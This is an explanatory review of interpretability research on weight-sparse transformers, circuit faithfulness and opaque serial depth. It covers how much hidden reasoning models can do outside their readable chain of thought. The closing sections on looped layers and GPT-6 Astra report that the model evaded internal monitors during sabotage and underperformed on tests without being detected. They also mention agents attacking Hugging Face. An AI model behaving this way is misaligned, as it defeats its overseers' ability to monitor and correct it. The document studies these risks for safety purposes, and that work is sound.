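
### Why scarce weights discourage superposition

A feature in superposition is usually spread over several neurons or channels, and the network needs a weight for each of them, once to write the feature and again to read it back. In the toy model's triangle, five of the six numbers that make up the three directions are nonzero, so writing and reading take ten weights:

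| Arrangement | Dimensions | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three features in a triangle | 2 | 10 |
| Three features with a dimension each | 3 | 6 |
| Two features in opposite directions | 1 | 4 |
| Two features with a dimension each | 2 | 4 |

The triangle saves dimensions but uses extra weights. This suits an ordinary network, which has few dimensions and can use every weight, but not a very wide network with few nonzero weights. However, the last two rows show that scarce weights don't discourage every kind of sharing, because two features that point in opposite directions along one neuron need no more weights than two features on separate neurons.

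### A transformer with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. Most had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. A weight at zero still received updates, so a large enough update could make it nonzero again. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, but much more mildly, allowing a quarter to be nonzero at each point.

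To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit's nodes are neurons, channels inside attention heads, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. Every node gets an on-off switch. With the model's weights fixed, a second round of training adjusts the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data, a method called mean ablation. This removes the node's information about the current input but keeps any constant that later layers depend on. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

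One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses an attention head, which compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token and copies a *value* from the tokens that match best. It works in four steps:

1. The starting vectors of the two opening tokens, one with a single quotation mark and one with a double, write to different residual channels.
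2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is practically constant. At the end of the string, the head therefore picks out the opening mark, whatever text lies in between, and copies its type.
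4. A positive value raises the score of the closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its second neuron stores two features in opposite directions, a kind of sharing that sparse weights allow. Sharing doesn't make the neuron harder to interpret here, because the two marks are alternatives and a reader can treat them as one variable.

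Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. Gao and colleagues realized that this algorithm should fail on long lists. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, two open brackets among 10 tokens would pass with an average of 0.2, but two among 40 would fail with an average of 0.05. The intact model made this mistake on long nested lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained unmatched ones. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that nobody had used to find it. Dense models of similar ability could also fail on long lists.

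The researchers chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The parts of these circuits also have connections to the rest of the model:

| Task | Main parts of the circuit | Their connections in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the string circuit by following the weights alone, without knowing the task. They doubt this would work for the other two circuits.

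### What readability costs

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Removing only a circuit from the model severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed total size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, as one would expect if features no longer have to share channels when there are more of them. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

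Circuit size also conflicted with another measure of interpretability. The researchers replaced each node in a circuit with one that could take only two values, to test whether the node's exact strength mattered. A node that works as an on-off signal is easier to explain. The results were noisy, but circuits generally survived this change better in models with more nonzero weights, so by this measure sparser weights made the models harder to interpret.

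Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Much of the difference comes from hardware. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Sparse models can't make full use of the faster units because their nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but not enough to make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to train frontier models this way.

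They therefore tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention and MLP block. The training objective was to match the dense model's predictions even when a computation started in one model and finished in the other. They then changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of producing a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both channels were hand-picked, and the models were small. The edits show that the bridges can be used to find and alter the relevant information in the dense model, but the dense model may process that information with a different algorithm from the sparse model's.

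### Small circuits that the model does not use

A search over thousands of switches might assemble a circuit that does the task in a way the intact model never does. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tests this possibility in small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on a third, which mostly supports the main finding. But the search also succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

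Another task was to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". In the examples used to search for circuits, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the intact model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81%. Many of the 77 circuits that had met the target gave it a probability close to zero, so they must have been choosing the opposite gender to the second name.

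Normalisation explains part of the problem. Switching nodes off shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales it back up, so the few remaining nodes can have much more influence than they do in the intact model. When Drori prevented this rescaling, the circuits became much larger. Drori also set inactive nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later concluded that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, choosing a pronoun took about 100 nodes. These results show that a small circuit can look convincing and be wrong. They are evidence against the search method more than against sparse training, and they don't account for the bracket circuit's successful predictions about the intact model.

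Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, guarded against these problems when studying image classifiers. Zhang limited the rescaling, trained each circuit to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and compared circuits only when they reproduced their models equally well. Zhang made the sparse models by pruning 70% or 90% of the weights in a trained vision transformer and retraining the rest. Pruning roughly doubled or quadrupled a measure of how modular the weights were, but it did not shrink the circuit for recognizing a class. That circuit contained 15% of the nodes in the dense model, and its share was 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points higher in the pruned models. The circuits did seem to contain what the model needed. In a pruned model that had not been retrained, restoring the weights removed from a class's circuit repaired most of the damage to that class, far more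 than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere.

When counted in weights instead of nodes, the circuits in the pruned models were about 3 and 9 times smaller. Deleting 70% or 90% of the weights in any fixed set of nodes would reduce the count by a similar factor, so this is weak evidence about whether the computation became simpler. Gao and colleagues' sixteenfold difference has the same problem because it also counts edges. Having fewer weights per node can't be the whole explanation for the smaller circuits, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. But nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between sparse and dense language models with a search that prevents these shortcuts.

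Zhang's models might also have been harder to untangle because pruning removed weights without adding nodes, leaving no spare nodes to separate features that shared one. If the argument about superposition is right, sparse weights should help much more in a network with nodes to spare. Zhang's models were also much less sparse, with at least a hundred times the proportion of nonzero weights in the sparsest language models.

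### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers who start with a task can find only the behaviours they thought to test. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from individual MLP weights instead. They removed only one weight at a time, which also avoids the problem of switching off thousands of nodes together.

For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate conditions describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a condition, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the condition held:

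recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.00, removing the weight raises it to 2.10, and restoring the weight under the condition lowers it to 2.01. The recovery is 1 − 0.01/0.10, or 0.9. Restoring the weight everywhere *except* where the condition holds should recover very little. A condition passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovered at most 25%, and it held for no more than half of the tokens. That last requirement ruled out conditions such as "always". The researchers then tested the best condition on text that the language model had not seen:

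| Model | Weights passing on the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Drori, sparse | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

The relative gap between sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter. Drori's pair is the fairest comparison because the two models have the same architecture apart from the constraint on their weights. Using a different language model to write the conditions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

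Still, the test somewhat favours sparse models. Each input to a neuron tends to matter more when there are nine than when there are hundreds, and almost none of the sampled weights in the dense models had a large effect on the loss. Conditions for weights with tiny effects are hard to confirm because noise can outweigh the effect. A dense model might also have understandable groups of weights even if no single weight is understandable.

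Passing the test is also a modest achievement, because a condition describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most of the conditions were lists of tokens, and few depended on tokens more than two or three positions away. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and several of its nine input weights had conditions that depended on how many digits the number had. These conditions are more precise than "detects digits", but they still don't explain what the model does with the number.

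### Making a dense model sparse afterwards

If sparse training is too expensive, it may be cheaper to convert a finished dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Replacing a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, inserts a row of new units between W's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B, and researchers can switch it off as they would a neuron. They fit A and B so that the product behaves like W on a small sample of the model's activations.

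For one matrix in GPT-2, this took a few thousand tokens of text, compared with about a million for methods that train a replacement. The circuits also needed fewer edges. Yan and colleagues then converted all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 and retrained only the nonzero values. The converted model reached a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and used less than 1% as much text. On two tasks, the two models' circuits were about the same size. On the other two, the converted model's circuits still passed the removal test, but removing the circuits of the model trained from scratch did little or no damage.

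This is a striking reduction, but about a third of the weights in both models were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models, and it is unclear whether the method would still work at that level. Yan and colleagues also compared their sparse matrices with dense ones whose product is exactly W. The dense ones needed more edges, so they conclude that sparsity matters and not just the extra units. That is probably right, but a unit in a dense factorization connects to nearly everything, so counting edges puts it at a large disadvantage from the start. The decomposition also isn't unique, since different settings or sample texts can produce different units.

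Attention can be made sparse in a similar way. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a finished model's attention much more selective without worsening its original loss. Dense models might also need less conversion than researchers have assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons could be as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. So part of the difficulty in interpreting dense models may have come from how researchers searched for circuits.

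### Letting only a few neurons fire

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) leaves the weights dense and restricts the activations. Its MLP layers apply ReLU and then a TopK rule, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. With K = 2, the activations 0.2, 3, 0.5 and 1 become 0, 3, 0 and 1. With SoLU, normalisation could restore features carried by small activations, but it cannot restore an activation that is exactly zero. The main model, trained on short children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and at most eight neurons per layer can fire for each token.

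They measured interpretability with an automated score. A language model reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, writes a description, and then uses the description to sort 20 new passages into ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not. Guessing would score 0.5 on average:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, at most 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
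| Dense, similar loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

Width alone accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers without its spare width. Each sparse neuron's role was mostly concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mostly combined the roles of about 150 sparse ones. This is what superposition would look like in a model of natural language instead of a toy problem, although the researchers forced the compression.

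A description can score high even when it leaves out a lot. Suppose it covers 80% of the passages that activate a neuron but misses a second meaning that accounts for the rest. It would correctly classify about eight of the ten passages that activate the neuron and perhaps all ten that don't, for a score of 0.9, which is higher than the sparse model's average. The score also favours neurons that respond to a single word, because they are easy to describe and recognize. As a partial check, the researchers inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

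The circuits were also small. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the model's probability for "eat". Across 15 other prompts, the median was 12 neurons. But the design already limits the choice to 40 active neurons per token, and each circuit explains only one prediction. Gao and colleagues' circuits had to work on every example of a task, so the circuit sizes are not comparable.

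### Width, sparsity and scale

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and values of K, and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons in each MLP layer divided by the number of residual channels. Lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. That is a modest trade-off for much sparser activations, but the extra width adds computation because the model must compute every neuron before it can select the K largest. Some neurons in very wide, sparse layers also go unused. With M = 64 and K = 8, 23% of them practically never fired. The formula fits five-layer models of children's stories, which need few of the abstract features that a larger model might need.

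The evidence on scale is less encouraging for sparse weights. Wider models had a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the 2026 conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the computation in even these models remain uninterpreted. The experiment with the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, converted only one of the model's matrices.

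Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, in the hope that larger dense models reuse the same kinds of circuit. At the present level of inefficiency, training a sparse model of that ability would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an equally able dense one. They suggest an option that needs less computation, which is to train a sparse model with bridges on a narrow set of inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusals, and leave the rest of the dense model unexplained. They also acknowledge that the circuits for complex behaviour could be enormous, and that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

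## Depth: how much a network computes between readable steps

Sparse weights limit how many values interact at one step of a computation. Depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Some researchers think depth makes networks easier to interpret, because many small steps can replace a few complicated ones. This argument applies to people who study a network's weights. Others think depth makes networks harder to interpret, because a deep network can do a lot of reasoning before it produces anything readable. That argument applies mostly to people who read the text a language model writes as it works.

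### Many small steps in place of one large one

The parity alarm, which sounds when an odd number of sensors are on, shows how depth can help. In the one-layer version of its network, every neuron reads every sensor. A deeper version can combine two values at a time:

odd(a, b) = relu(a + b) − 2 relu(a + b − 1)

This equals 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. Applying it to sensors 1 and 2, then to sensors 3 and 4, and then to the two results gives the parity of all four. Computing the parity of forty sensors takes 39 copies of this function, arranged in six levels, and each copy combines only two values. The one-layer version is readable only because all the sensors count equally, so a reader can replace them with their sum, which isn't possible for most functions.

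A function is *compositionally sparse* if it consists of parts that each depend on only a few variables. Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio proved that deep networks can exploit this structure. Suppose a smooth function of n variables is a tree of two-variable functions, and a network has to approximate it to within an error of ε. Leaving out constant factors, the number of neurons it may need is

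one hidden layer: (1/ε)^(n/m)

deep network with the same tree: (n − 1) × (1/ε)^(2/m)

Here m is the number of times the function can be differentiated, a measure of its smoothness. With eight variables, m = 2 and an error of 0.01, the shallow network needs about 100 million neurons and the deep one about 700. According to a blog post from the Poggio Lab at MIT, adding layers generally helps more than widening existing ones in practice too.

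People can relate up to four variables, so a deep network that combines only two at a time may be readable from its weights. The theorem proves only that such a network exists. Training can also produce a deep network that gives the right outputs while each neuron takes hundreds of inputs. Poggio and his colleagues have since argued that every function a computer can compute efficiently is compositionally sparse. If they are right, unreadable networks also compute compositionally sparse functions, so compositional sparsity can't explain why other networks are readable.

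Extra levels also give a reader more intermediate results to learn, and unfamiliar concepts slowed people down most in the experiments with alien rule sets. Complexity theorists have proved that some questions about a network get harder to answer as it gets deeper. There is little direct evidence that depth makes networks easier to interpret. Bau and colleagues found the most concept detectors in the deepest of four image classifiers, but those classifiers differed in many other ways.

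### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A language model runs its layers in order, once for each token it produces. Each layer can use only results from the layers below it, including results that attention retrieves from earlier tokens. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in again. A calculation with more consecutive steps than fit into one pass through the layers therefore has to go through the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem.

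How much of its working a model has to write down depends on how many consecutive steps it can fit into one pass. For example, a model asked whether an odd or even number of a thousand sensors are on could write "odd" or "even" after each sensor, and a reader could then find the exact sensor where it went wrong. The model might instead combine the sensors in pairs inside its layers, then combine the results in pairs, and write only the answer after ten such levels.

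### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this argument using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. In that field, a circuit is a diagram of elementary operations, unlike the circuits that interpretability researchers look for inside a network. They didn't count layers because it is unclear what counts as one. A normalisation might be its own layer or part of another, and attention involves many more operations than a simple multiplication by weights.

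Each operation in the diagram either transforms a single number, as ReLU does, or combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The diagram's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Operations that can happen side by side count as one step, so 1,000 numbers can be summed in ten steps by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. A network's depth is the depth of the *shallowest* diagram that computes the same function.

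The diagram's size must also grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters in the network. Without this limit, one could replace a deep network with a table that lists the right output for every possible input. The table would be shallower, but that would not mean the original network did no long reasoning.

The next step is to mark certain values in the diagram as readable. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens it reads and writes. Each readable value is a function of other readable values, and the model's *opaque serial depth* is the depth of the deepest such function. This is roughly the length of the longest stretch of computation that passes through no readable value.

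Finding the shallowest diagram for a real network is probably intractable, but any diagram that computes the right function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' algorithm starts from each readable value and works backwards. At every operation, it adds the depth of that operation to the largest depth among its inputs, and it stops when it reaches another readable value. Adding up n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up. Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons, and one output:

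| Part of the network | Multiplying by weights | Adding up | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is 9. If a person could read the outputs of the second hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would be only 6, though the network would compute the same thing. This partly reconciles the two views of depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to have high serial depth overall, so that they can reason well, but low depth between readable points.

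They also calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

| Model | Layers | Maximum length of text, in tokens | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,768 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 |

Most of these steps come from long sums. A vector in the smallest model has 1,152 numbers, so every sum over a vector takes 11 steps, and a typical layer takes 169 steps in all. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

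These are upper bounds, so a low bound rules out long hidden reasoning, but the model may do none even when the bound is high. It might not use the available steps for reasoning, or there might be a much shallower diagram that nobody has found.

### The comparison with mixtures of experts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code. Its bounds for Gemma 3 were about 28% higher than their hand-calculated ones, but it takes seconds instead of hours. It needs only the architecture, so developers could run it before training a model.

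As a demonstration, they gave it a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters. The program returned 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth than dense models. There is a sensible reason to expect this. Experts in the same layer work side by side, so adding more of them adds parameters without adding steps. But the two models differ in much more than their experts:

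| | Mixture of experts | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Numbers in each vector | 2,048 | 3,840 |
| Length of text, in tokens | 512 | 128,000 |

Reducing Gemma's result in proportion to the number of layers would already bring it down to about 6,600. A later comparison goes the other way. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used the same program on Google's Gemma 4 models, with texts of the same length. The program gave 21,235 steps for the 26B A4B model, a mixture of experts, and 13,750 for the dense 31B model. It may have missed a shortcut in the mixture, so this doesn't prove that experts increase depth, but their effect is not settled.

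### How depth grows in other designs

Broad families of design differ much more. In this table, L is the number of layers, D the number of values in each vector, T the length of the text in tokens, and K the number of reasoning steps the model takes without writing anything. The last column uses L = 50, D = 4,096, T = 131,072 and K = 10,000 as an example. It leaves out constant factors, so it is useful only for comparing the rows.

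| Design | How opaque serial depth grows | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.6 million |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors | K × L × (log T + log D) | 14.5 million |
| Model with an unreadable long-term memory | No limit | – |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | L × (log T + log D) | 1,450 |

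A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so an unreadable path can run the whole length of the text. But some recurrent designs are much shallower than this formula suggests. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mamba, a well-known example, can be evaluated in parallel with only a logarithmic increase in depth. The parity alarm has the same property. A tree can combine its forty sensors in six levels, instead of the forty steps it takes to go along the row.

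In *latent reasoning*, a model reasons in vectors instead of written tokens. In COCONUT, a method that Meta researchers introduced in 2024, the model feeds its final vector straight back into the first layer. One attraction is that a vector can hold more information than a token. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits. The vector in the smallest Gemma 3 model has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, which leaves room for about a thousand times as much. Engels and colleagues mention this as an incentive for developers to give up text. They also point out that models learn to reason in natural language early on, and that moving them away from it would probably take a lot of further training.

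A model with an unreadable memory could retrieve a vector from an earlier session, work on it further, store the result, and repeat this in later sessions. No property of a single session limits how much hidden reasoning could go into that vector.

### Who decides what is readable

All these results depend on which values someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those values. The other is to look at how training shaped them. If it pushed them to imitate human writing or look good to human judges, and towards little else, the model should use them with roughly the meaning they have for us. Reinforcement learning for correct answers weakens that argument because it rewards any text that helps the model reach those answers, whether or not people can follow it.

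Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wanted a rule that developers could apply before training. They count tokens as readable only under these conditions:

- The model learned to produce them by imitating media that people understand, which can include computer code and images.
- Nobody has added outputs that lack such a meaning, such as vectors or newly invented tokens.
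- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data. This closes a loophole in which a developer converts vectors into blocks of words and back again.

Training corrections from later steps also must not flow back through the tokens, because they would change the tokens to suit those steps regardless of what the tokens mean to people.

This rule is stricter than the earlier criteria about changes to the design, but more lenient about the effects of training:

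| What passes from one step to the next | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Readable | Readable |
| Chain of thought garbled by heavy reinforcement learning | May stop being readable | Readable |
| Weighted average of several possible tokens | Readable | Not readable |
| Vectors trained only to help solve problems | Probably not readable | Not readable |

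Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count garbled text as readable, because nobody can tell from a design whether training will garble the text. This makes their measure closer to a property of the architecture, though it also accounts for the training method and how a developer deploys the model. Researchers using the measure also need to test directly whether people can follow the text.

They also allow more powerful elementary operations. Any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one step, and a diagram can have up to 10²⁶ operations. For an ordinary transformer, the depth is then roughly

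L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17), or 1,976. Their more careful calculation gives 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the same model with the same readable tokens. A depth on its own therefore means little. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

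By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth would increase by about 22% a year and double every three or four years.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest models, exposes a flaw in the definition. Each of its 61 layers runs an iterative normalisation routine twice, which adds 12,200 steps in total. But the routine takes in only 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned weights, so no dangerous reasoning could happen there. Sheffield and colleagues accept that their measure misclassifies these steps, and suggest that a better measure might give less weight to steps that involve very little computation.

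### A model that writes in drafts

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, shows that how much a network computes between readable steps can depend heavily on which values count as readable. It is a text diffusion model, so it starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises the whole canvas up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Each revision passes on a draft of the text and a vector for every position. The vector is an average of the model's representations of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token at that position.

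Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the drafts and vectors are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

In practice, the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the highest bound to about a third.

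To find out which calculation was more appropriate, they removed most of the information from the vectors by keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3%. This did not lower the model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% were the same as, or similar in meaning to, a token within ten positions in the final text. Most of the useful information therefore seemed to consist of guesses about the final text.

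This is good evidence, although the matching was loose. Common words and punctuation marks often appear within ten positions of almost anything, so some matches would occur by chance. The experiment also measured average performance, and the vectors might matter more for a few unusual problems. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, the model has high depth because it passes on vectors that it did not learn by imitating human media, however well researchers can decode them. Their rule is easier to apply in advance, but developers get no credit under it for making a new design readable.

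Engels and colleagues also tested monitors, AI systems that read a model's text and answer questions about its reasoning. Monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. But most answers were long enough to fill several canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes its tokens. The test therefore provides little evidence about reasoning within a single canvas.

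### Looped layers and GPT-6 Astra

These questions became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, would make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also known as looping. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains it using Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 layers. After a token's vector has passed through all 22 layers, the model sends it through them again before producing the next token, so it performs 44 layers of computation with the weights of 22. Another open model, Ouro, runs 48 layers four times.

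Running all the layers k times multiplies opaque serial depth by k. A looped model is no more opaque than an ordinary model of the same total depth, but looping makes extra depth easier to obtain. It saves the memory that more weights would need, but not the computation. It can also let people add depth after training. Raschka describes a research model trained with varying numbers of loops, so that users can choose to run 8, 32 or 64.

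One variant would add far more depth. Transformers store some of their results for earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them. If the early layers could read results stored by later loops, an unreadable path could run from token to token without going through the text. Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth would then grow in proportion to the length of the text, as it does in a recurrent network.

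The report alarmed AI safety experts. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's definition, who thought the technique was possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" if the report was accurate. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes other objections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Reading the agents' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to find out what happened. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

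Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reporting was confused. Raschka quotes him as saying that Astra and the company's other leading models have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has still not officially confirmed that Astra uses loops. Raschka thinks it highly likely, but notes that Pachocki's statement could also describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three or four loops, assuming each pass is shallower than GPT-4.

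If Pachocki's statement covers every unreadable path, it rules out the most alarming possibilities, because latent reasoning at scale would multiply depth by hundreds or thousands. It is less informative about smaller changes. By Sheffield and colleagues' projection, ordinary scaling would have doubled depth in the roughly three and a half years between the releases of GPT-4 and Astra, but open models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4. If OpenAI's other recent models had also stayed at or below GPT-4's depth, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. Pachocki also didn't specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer, which would matter if Astra's loops shared stored results.

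### Whether looping made Astra harder to monitor

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. It also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It scored 60.9% on a measure of this ability, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

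Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well people can monitor their models. Disclosing these results was in keeping with that request.

The results fit the theory of opaque serial depth fairly well. Under that theory, a model with limited depth should be able to do easy tasks without writing out its reasoning, but should need to write it out for hard ones. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that Astra still struggles to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. But this would be true of any transformer that reasons in text, so it is not evidence that loops caused the decline.

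Raschka argued in an earlier post that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as adding ordinary layers would, but does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. Astra's reasoning is shorter than Sol's at a given level of accuracy, but this may be because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

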